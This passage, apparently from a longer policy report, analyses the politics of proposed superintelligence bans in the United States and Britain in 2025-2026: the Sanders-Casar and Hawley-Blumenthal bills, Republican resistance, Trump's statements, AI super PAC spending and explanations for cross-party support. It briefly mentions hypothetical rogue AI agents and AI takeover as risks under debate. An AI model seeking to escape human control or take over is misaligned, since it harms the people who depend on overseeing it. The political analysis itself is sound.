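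Bannon and Sanders were both hostile to the technology companies and called their leaders oligarchs, but they disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. That meant no American chips for China, whether sold legally or smuggled.

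These positions can be combined. The Sanders–Casar bill includes export controls, and the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War while negotiating arms treaties with it. Sanders used the same history to defend a treaty, praising Ronald Reagan, whom he called an "arch-conservative", for sitting down with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the two speakers disagreed about whether to offer China a deal first or cut it off first.

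Their disagreement over how to act mattered more for the bill. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and said "this is going to have to be executive action". That gave Republican members of Congress no reason to co-sponsor any bill. It also left the decision to Trump, who the day before had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In his speech, Bannon told conservatives that they could worry about AI and criticise its makers, but he gave them little reason to support Sanders and Casar's solution.

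### Sponsors and progress by December 2026

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Published 23 September 2026 |
| Republican sponsors | Hawley | None |
| Democratic sponsors | Blumenthal | Casar |
| Independent sponsors | None | Sanders, who sits with the Democrats |
| Systems covered | Over 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more for the pause; no compute threshold in the published definition for the ban |
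| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |
| Furthest known stage | Senate Commerce Committee | Published without a bill number |

Hawley and Blumenthal found it hard to recruit anyone else. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a record from November 2025, lists Blumenthal as the only co-sponsor, and news reports in September 2026 still attributed the bill to the same two senators. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. On 30 September Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it.

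Neither bill had become law by December 2026, and neither seems to have had a committee vote. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it acts first. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a ban would have needed about a dozen Republicans even if every Democrat and both independents had supported it.

### Why possible allies held back

When the bill came out, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist and chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited its sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously and urging Congress to act, but he did not endorse the ban. Roll Call quoted him as saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not say in the statement which part of the bill went too far. He was probably not objecting to international limits on AI, since he had written in the Washington Examiner on 2 September that Trump and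 Xi should agree an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end reckless competition over AI.

According to Casar, some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would start the pause immediately and leave the agreement for later. Casar replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply supports binding rules but does not address the objection that China could continue development.

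Cappelletti reported that some AI company staff supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements made it harder to dismiss the bill as a product of ignorance about AI, but neither man could deliver votes for it in Congress.

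Many Democrats also preferred milder measures. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, supported a pause the day after the assembly, although the sponsors' announcements do not list her as a supporter of the bill. Ro Khanna, a prominent progressive in the House, responded to the bill's publication by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 was pending, had published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates, also chose regulation over a ban.

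### What kept Republicans away?

Several Republicans sponsored other AI bills around the same time, so the party's members were not uniformly unwilling to regulate AI.

| Bill | What it would do | Republican sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents | Mike Lawler |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Require a human-operated kill switch | Nathaniel Moran |
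| Frontier Act | Regulate AI comprehensively | Jay Obernolte |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require federal testing of the largest systems | Josh Hawley |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a department to license it | None |

Some Republicans were willing to support compulsory rules as well as voluntary ones, so something more specific than opposition to compulsory rules must have put them off the ban, or at least made it less attractive than the alternatives. The most obvious possible reasons are the bill's sponsors, the new department, the pause and the ban itself.

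Sanders is a democratic socialist and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they were openly pitching the issue to their own side. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives saw the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Earlier in the year, Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists", as quoted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). A Republican co-sponsor would have been helping the other party build a campaign. When someone reposted Dahlkamp and Brugger's article on Free Republic, a conservative forum, the tags included "bancommunism" and "banberniesanders". A few anonymous tags are very weak evidence, but they are consistent with the early stages of negative polarization.

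The evidence suggests that the sponsors were not the only obstacle to bipartisan support. Hawley had worked with Sanders on a 2025 bill to cap credit card interest at 10%, so Sanders's name does not rule out a Republican partner. S. 2938 had a well-known Republican as its lead sponsor but had not gained a second Republican sponsor. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres without any co-sponsors (U.S. Senate, 2026). No Democrat joined him either, so the bill's content may have been as much of an obstacle as his sponsorship.

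The new department is a less convincing explanation. Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran had proposed a federal office to review advanced AI in 2024, and Hawley's bill at least raises the question of whether a new agency is needed. Still, a cabinet department that hands out charters and supervises "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" is a much bigger commitment. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, put that phrase and the corporate death penalty at the top of its report (Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*). Those details would be easy to use in a primary against a Republican who backed the bill.

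The pause conflicts most directly with the reasons Republicans gave for opposing AI rules. Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). There, Rick Scott of Florida warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want to fall behind China. A law that immediately stopped American companies from training large models, with no equivalent in China, would be close to the worst case for both senators.

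But Scott and Ernst were at a hearing where Hawley was promoting much milder ideas. He planned a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and their customers liable for reckless use. If competition with China was a reason for caution even about these ideas, removing the pause would not have won most Republicans over to a ban. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting, which suggests smaller steps had a better chance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to Trump's opposition to regulation, which affected every bill in the table.

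The ban's own effect is harder to judge because Sanders and Casar tied it to everything else. The right does not always oppose a ban: in Britain that same month, Conservatives were among the more than 70 parliamentarians who supported Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence. But those Conservatives were in opposition and their support embarrassed a Labour government, whereas Republicans would have had to defy their own president six weeks before an election.

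The pause was probably the bill's biggest problem for Republicans who might have considered it, and its sponsors made it easier for other Republicans to ignore. Both judgements are tentative, because Republicans had only a few days to read the full text before the House left Washington. A short bill sponsored by Hawley that banned superintelligence and did nothing else would be a much better test of how Republicans feel about a ban.

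## Opposition from the White House, the technology industry and free-market critics

In September 2026, Donald Trump became the most powerful opponent of a superintelligence ban, having called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A Republican who co-sponsored a ban that month would have had to defy him. Before that month, the White House had barely mentioned the idea, but it had been fighting AI regulation of any kind, as had the industry's largest political fund.

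### The case for winning a race, 2025

In 2025 the administration argued that the United States was racing China in AI and that regulation would make it lose. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, released in July, promised to remove rules that slowed companies down. But it also called for research on controlling AI systems and for federal evaluation of the security risks of the most advanced models.

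White House officials rarely responded directly to a proposed ban, though Sriram Krishnan complained about a "Stop AI" letter that October. The race argument applies to a ban in the United States alone, as MIRI's own researchers accept, but it is much weaker against a treaty that also stops China. It also depends on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will control it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

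### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The same administration was sometimes strict with AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

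Officials described the framework to a handful of companies but did not publish it. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Josh Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing of models but wanted "a little more process around it", Roll Call reported. The Trump administration was evidently willing to hold back a model by executive decision, but it opposed laws that would require it to.

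### The president's posts in September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump's first response, at a golf tournament in Ireland the next day, was fairly mild. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said "we can put guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he believed would not happen. He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

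By Monday he was much angrier. In six posts on his social network, he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called its members traitors, and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he thought the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

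Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026) argued in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was rewriting a complicated debate in the partisan language of his earlier fights. David Sacks had already claimed that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" included former Biden officials, and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

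This was a very clear elite cue to Republicans that anyone worried about AI had fallen for a Democratic trick. But the most prominent warnings that week came from the heads of AI companies, including Musk, who had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. Republican voters who followed the news therefore heard conflicting messages from people they might trust.

The following week, at the United Nations on 22 September, Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Two days later, as he prepared to meet China's president, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He had already opposed American limits on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, so his objections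 now covered both a national ban and an international one that also bound China.

His views are harder to interpret because he uses "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, including chatbots. At the UN he said he would use the term because the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He opposes controls on "SI", but he may never have considered separately whether companies should build systems that outperform all humans.

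### Softer words in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and voter anger over data centres helped them, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Trump discussed the Republican losses and AI in an interview broadcast five days later (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also seemed open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far he would go.

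Trump gave a partial answer on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said AI was "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that governments had to manage carefully. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that the United States would not allow anything that stifled the technology. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), his government had moved days earlier to limit Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips. Two months before the summit, Trump had called the dangers a hoax. He now called them manageable, but his opposition to strict rules had hardly changed.

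### Republicans in Congress

House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted on 13 September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed one big meeting with the industry's leaders, ABC News reported. Two days later he rejected a halt, saying that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. Roll Call published those remarks eight days before Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill.

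Republican leaders in the Senate were less dismissive of legislation. John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but the talks stalled at the end of the month. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, disputed the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to lead "a kind of Manhattan Project" to regulate itself, parts of which Congress could then make law.

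Roll Call also reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Leaders who wanted to organise their members against regulation would probably have used the lunch to do so.

Some House Republicans doubted AI companies' motives more than the technology. Troy Downing of Montana said the executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own firms, so something else must be going on. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted large companies that wanted to use government power against their competitors. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quoted both men and Jay Obernolte of California, who wanted Congress to act before AI had its "Chernobyl moment". Obernolte thought Trump had been attacking excessive regulation, not all oversight, which let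 him agree with the president while promoting his own bill.

The suspicion has some basis. LaCasse reported that OpenAI lobbied Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, and a large company can usually afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small one. But Knott's theory fits licensing and testing much better than a ban, which would forbid the product the largest companies say they are trying to build. Trump made the opposite complaint, asking why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would bankrupt them.

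The answer to Downing's question is that a company falls behind its rivals if it stops alone, so it may sincerely want a rule that stops everyone. Johnson and Trump reason the same way when they say the United States cannot stop unless China does.

### What the industry's money was for

Two networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, competed to influence the midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. The sums below come mostly from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, and the last row comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

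| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders: $125 million in total | Anthropic: $40 million to the network's nonprofit |
| Passed to the Democratic arm | $20 million | About $19 million |
| Passed to the Republican arm | $20 million | About $8 million |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

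Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The nonprofit that received them also funds Public First's super PACs, and the law does not require it to name its donors.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a figure of $250 million, but $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry. Campaigns and outside groups spent far more, $11 billion, on political advertising in the whole election.

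Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the biggest target. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary in June, 42% of their total spending on primaries. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

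The networks were more cautious after that. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats did well in general that night, so these losses are weak evidence that AI money hurt any candidate.

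None of this spending seems to have been aimed at a ban. Sanders and Casar published their bill after the primaries, when the networks had already spent most of their money. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the industry's purpose in July as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them. The advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". An industry fund that spent $8 million to defeat the co-author of a disclosure law would presumably spend far more to stop a ban, but no ban came close enough to passing to make that necessary.

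Smaller groups opposed the industry's candidates. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, targeted both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulation, targeted only Republicans in its Senate advertising. It spent $2.5 million opposing Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas, according to Gold (2026) in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

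### The free-market and civil-liberties case

One economic argument against prohibition is that people would lose the benefits of AI. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, told reporters that AI would cure cancer. On this argument, a law that delayed such a cure by ten years would lead to a great many deaths, and politicians would have little reason to consider them because nobody would attribute them to the law. Patronis also doubted that Congress knew enough to direct a new technology, and Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex to rush.

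Markets have an advantage over a ban because companies can try many approaches and drop the ones that fail, while a ban commits everyone to a single judgement before the evidence is available. Knott made a related point, saying that protecting AI for good required "more than one option". Critics can add that governments have overestimated dangers before. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition for much of the 1990s, then relaxed its export rules, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology.

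Civil libertarians worry more about enforcement. AI runs on general-purpose chips, and researchers share it as code and papers, so officials who wanted to prevent superintelligence would have to monitor hardware and restrict publication. In June 2026, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and in September the president attacked the company's chief executive by name and called opponents of AI traitors. Nothing indicates that the two events were connected, but anyone troubled by either should hesitate before giving the same officials the power to decide which AI research is a crime.

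Supporters of a ban can answer much of this criticism. A narrow ban would still allow medical AI, and Casar looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". But this reply depends on how the ban is drafted, and the definition in the Sanders–Casar summary might well cover useful general systems. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and nobody could recall an uncontrolled superintelligence the way a company recalls a faulty car. People who would normally leave a risk to the market might accept a rule against one that falls on everybody. The comparison with encryption also fails, because there was never a risk that encryption software would act on its own.

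Supporters of a ban could answer concerns about government power better than they usually do. Officials already had enough authority to pull a model from the market in June, without a new law from Congress. A statute with a fixed threshold, a published procedure and a right of appeal could restrict officials more than export controls do. This argument does not apply to a law with a vague definition and 20-year prison sentences, and it would do little to reassure people who think no government should have such authority at all.

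All of these replies depend on the danger being real. Someone who shares Dean Ball's estimate of about a 0.01% chance of a murderous AI takeover will probably find the drawbacks of a ban too great, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will probably accept most of them. Free-market critics and campaigners often disagree mainly about this probability, even when they seem to be arguing about liberty.

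### The progressive objection

Critics on the left have mainly complained that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made this case against the pause letter in 2023. They pointed to exploited workers, the use of people's data without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, harm comes from the choices of people and corporations, and stories about powerful future machines help those corporations avoid responsibility.

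Like Knott and Downing, progressives who raise this objection suspect that companies benefit from describing their products as dangerously powerful. But progressives usually want stricter rules on existing products, while the two Republicans wanted to avoid hasty rules.

The concern about attention is reasonable because Congress has limited time. In September 2026, it spent the last weeks before the election mostly on rogue agents and extinction. Some safety bills also involved a trade. Roll Call reported that Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that this made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. A progressive could fairly object to giving up state protections in return for federal rules about catastrophes.

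But concern about superintelligence does not seem to have crowded out anger about existing harms. In the election that followed the warnings about extinction, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Sanders talks about lost jobs and superintelligence in the same speeches. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a progressive watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The objection is stronger against campaigners who ask only for a ban on superintelligence than against a bill that also regulates the AI people use now.

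### The three signs in 2025 and in late 2026

None of the three signs of a partisan backlash appeared in 2025. Advisers such as Sacks and Krishnan were hostile, but no party leadership told its members to reject a superintelligence ban, polls found that majorities of both parties wanted caution, and Congress had no ban to vote on. This result is weak because hardly any powerful opponents had engaged with the idea. The White House was busy with state AI laws, and Leading the Future had only just started.

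By late September 2026 the first sign had partly appeared. Republican leaders opposed the ban. The Speaker had rejected a moratorium, and the president had told the country that the danger was a Democratic hoax. Among other Republicans, however, Thune kept negotiating, Tillis disagreed in public, and Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents two weeks later. Democratic leaders had not committed to the ban. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, cited Trahan's much milder bill as an example of his party's work on AI. Both parties were divided over how far to regulate AI.

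The second sign had not appeared. The September poll for Data for Progress still found 63% of Republicans in favour of the Sanders–Casar proposal, although it came too soon to measure the full effect of Trump's posts. There is little evidence for the third sign. The bill had no Republican sponsor, but it had only two sponsors and never came to a vote.

If the parties divide over AI, Democrats may contribute as much to the split as Republicans. ABC News reported that Barack Obama urged his party in September to campaign on AI, with a plan for safety, children and jobs. LaCasse described House Democrats' preparations for an AI committee with subpoena power if they won the chamber, and they then won it. The committee's hearings would give Republicans, including those who had disagreed with Trump in September, a reason to defend the administration's record on AI.

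## Why support crossed party lines: the explanations compared

By late 2026, proposals to restrict superintelligence had supporters on the left and the right, but some proposals had far more supporters than others. These differences help test seven explanations for the cross-party support, which make different predictions about which proposals would succeed or fail.

| Proposal | Main demand | Detail | Cost to a supporter | Backers | Opponents |
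| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Ban, licensing and a treaty | High | Little; there was no list to join | Some AI safety specialists | Other specialists, over its design |
| ControlAI's British statement (from 2024) | Binding regulation | Very low | Ridicule, mainly for the first signers | Labour, Green and nationalist politicians; Conservatives, mostly peers | Ministers, who promised no law |
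| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Compulsory testing | High | Responsibility for new powers and fines | One Republican and one Democratic senator | Dean Ball |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Ban until two conditions hold | Low | Reputation, especially for people in office | Conservative broadcasters, former Democratic officials, retired officers, faith leaders, scientists | Ball and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan |
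| MIRI's agreement (2025) | End to large training runs | Very high | High for a serving politician | No party; former officials praised the related book | Few people discussed it |
| Sobel's bill and the letter supporting it (2026) | Ban | Moderate | For Labour MPs, defying their government | More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties | The Labour government |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Ban, pause and a new department | High | Responsibility for prison terms and closing companies | Progressives; no Republican sponsor | Republican leaders |

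Seven cases are too few to settle much, and the British and American cases differ in more than their wording. The seven cases can still provide evidence against an explanation that predicts the wrong pattern.

### Vague texts that cost little to sign

Ball objected that the October 2025 statement did not explain how a ban would work. If proposals drew support across party lines because they were vague and required little of their backers, that support should shrink as proposals become more detailed and require more.

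In the United States, more detailed proposals had fewer prominent backers. Hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement at its launch, while the two bills had two sponsors each and no serving politician backed MIRI's agreement, the most detailed text.

But signing had downsides for some people. No serving member of Congress is confirmed to have signed the statement, which would be odd if signing had no downsides. In Britain, García Martínez found that ControlAI's early supporters saw more risk in taking a public stance than later ones did, and that this slowed recruitment.

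Britain also provides the best evidence against the view that vagueness alone held the coalition together. The letter supporting Sobel's ban had only about a quarter fewer signers than ControlAI's mild statement had at Westminster, though they were not all the same people. If vagueness were the only explanation, support should have fallen much further when the demand changed from regulation to prohibition.

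Vague wording also removes reasons to refuse, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to agree. A one-sentence call for a wealth tax could have been just as vague, but the conservative commentator Glenn Beck probably would not have signed it.

### Distrust of technology companies

Many commentators have suggested that hostility to the industry motivated the support. The journalist Nicky Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, described a split in Trump's coalition between technology figures such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, the populists were on the same side as Bernie Sanders and union leaders. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued more broadly that the industry expects Americans to put up with enormous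 disruption now for a future that its own builders call either miraculous or apocalyptic, and that this had created the conditions for "a generational populist backlash".

If this explanation is right, populists in both parties should join first and friends of business last. Bannon and Sanders fit well, since both attack the companies' leaders as oligarchs. The former Conservative ministers in the House of Lords and Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, fit badly. None of them is an obvious populist, and Mullen worried that people would lose control of the machines.

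Some of the hostility on the American right also had little to do with AI. Woolf noted that the far-right influencer Laura Loomer was attacking Krishnan's appointment before Trump took office, and that populists resented the visas technology companies use to hire foreign staff. Raising the visa fee to $100,000 did not placate them. Someone could strongly dislike Silicon Valley because of this dispute and have no opinion about superintelligence.

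Distrust of AI companies can also make people less likely to support a ban. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the industry, told Woolf that AI companies started talking about doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their products look revolutionary. McNamee saw no way for "a thing that applies statistical processes to stored data" to threaten humanity, except by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution. In September 2026, the Republican congressmen Troy Downing and Brad Knott were also suspicious of the companies' motives, which made them wary of new rules. Distrust therefore better explains why AI companies had so few defenders than why anyone wanted to prohibit superintelligence.

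### One demand, several reasons

Max Tegmark said the signers of the October 2025 statement reached the same demand for different reasons, from military security to the dignity of work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The conservative outlet Blaze Media took the shared concern of the Vatican and Silicon Valley's "atheist, polyamorous" rationalists as a sign of the issue's importance.

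The people Woolf interviewed had very little in common. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, said that trying to build a mind greater than the human one was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traced much of the concern on the right to the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, worried about children. Her legislature had just passed a law to protect them from some uses of AI, and the proposed federal moratorium would have undone it.

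A coalition like this can be expected to agree on a general aim but disagree over the details. Curi saw roughly this at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, where most speakers wanted stronger safeguards, but not necessarily the same ones. The organisers' declaration was broad enough for all of them, calling for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable.

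The same reasons often led people to support something much weaker than a ban. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution, but said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. One of them, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and tells his students that AI may write them an outline but not a manuscript. Johnnie Moore, also an evangelical, signed a call for prohibition. Faith can explain why each of them cared about AI, but not why only Moore supported prohibition. It is also fairly easy to list the reasons of a coalition's members after it has formed.

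The British evidence also fits this explanation poorly. García Martínez advised against changing the message to suit a party, because politicians would notice and stop trusting the messenger. If Conservative and Labour members had needed different reasons, a single argument should have failed with one side. It did worse with Conservative MPs, only three of whom signed ControlAI's statement, but it worked well with Conservative peers.

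### Does a ban look simpler than licensing?

A conservative who dislikes regulators might prefer a law that forbids one thing over an agency that has to approve everything. Hardly anyone has made this argument about superintelligence. Ball came closest when he said he would not have objected to a call for a permanent ban. Mowshowitz, writing on TheZvi, suspected that Ball would have objected anyway.

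Simplicity seems to explain little of the ban's support across party lines. If it mattered much, Republicans should find a ban easier to support than testing or licensing, but individual Republicans in Congress sponsored bills for testing, a kill switch and comprehensive regulation, and none sponsored the ban. Voters of both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban when the AI Policy Institute offered them the choice.

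This is not a clean test, because Sanders and Casar attached a pause and a cabinet department to their ban. In any case, a flat ban is much less simple than it looks. ControlAI's plan needed three kinds of licence, and MIRI's would put American and Chinese inspectors in data centres. A Republican who studied either would find far more bureaucracy than in Josh Hawley's testing bill. Simplicity could therefore attract only people who had read just the one-sentence version, and for them its appeal is hard to distinguish from that of vagueness.

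### An issue neither party had claimed

Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of what to think. He thought Trump was signalling that the technology companies would lead America to a golden age, while Richard Blumenthal, Marsha Blackburn and Greene were signalling that voters should be suspicious. The political scientist John Zaller described the general pattern in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Well-informed voters in both parties tend to move with their leaders when those leaders agree, and to split when they split. AI was unusual in 2025 because Republicans could hear both messages from their own side.

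Many politicians had not taken a position because they knew little about the subject. García Martínez quoted a campaigner, writing as Mass_Driver, who met people from at least five congressional offices in December 2024 and found them surprised that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked the same campaigner for materials to help explain what a data centre was.

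This explanation predicts that support will weaken on one side once its leaders take a position, and September 2026 was the first chance to test this. In the second week of the month, Axios reported that even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on state laws, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Within days Trump had called the danger a hoax, and by the end of the month the Senate talks that included Cruz had stalled. The order of events fits the prediction, but the talks may also have stalled because Congress was running out of time before an election, and Hawley carried on regardless.

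Two facts are harder to explain by weak party cues. Republican leaders had already been sending signals in 2025, but the cues from the right were contradictory more than weak. Transformer reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI a week before the October statement came out, and Bannon, Beck and Moore signed it anyway. In Britain, Labour had in a sense claimed the issue by promising binding regulation in its manifesto, yet Conservatives signed a text that called on the government to keep that promise.

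Observers also disagreed about whether either party had claimed the issue yet. Axios thought Sanders's proposed ban did not fit neatly into the traditional left-right divide. *The current AI strategic landscape* gave a gloomier account, with the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other.

### Organisers who recruited on both sides

The Future of Life Institute sought out conservatives such as Bannon and Beck, and ControlAI wrote to a wide range of politicians. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a larger effort to persuade the general public, in which AI safety groups were sponsoring social media posts, working with the YouTube star Hank Green, and running an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators. Jeffrey Ladish, who had signed the October statement, appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary,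 *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views. Some campaigners planned appeals to the right in particular. *The current AI strategic landscape* listed angles that might interest right-wing readers, to help avoid polarisation.

Recruitment could explain the cross-party support on the published lists, which reflect the organisers' contacts, but it does not explain the polls. National samples of Republicans and Democrats also favoured restrictions, and very few of those people can have heard from a campaigner. García Martínez reported that by early 2026 some politicians were getting involved without any contact from ControlAI, after seeing colleagues speak in public.

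Similar efforts also produced different results across parties. ControlAI won over far more Labour MPs than Conservative ones, and none from Reform UK. Deliberate recruitment best explains why Steve Bannon and Susan Rice appeared on the same list of signatories, but it cannot explain why they agreed to sign.

### Opponents with nearer targets

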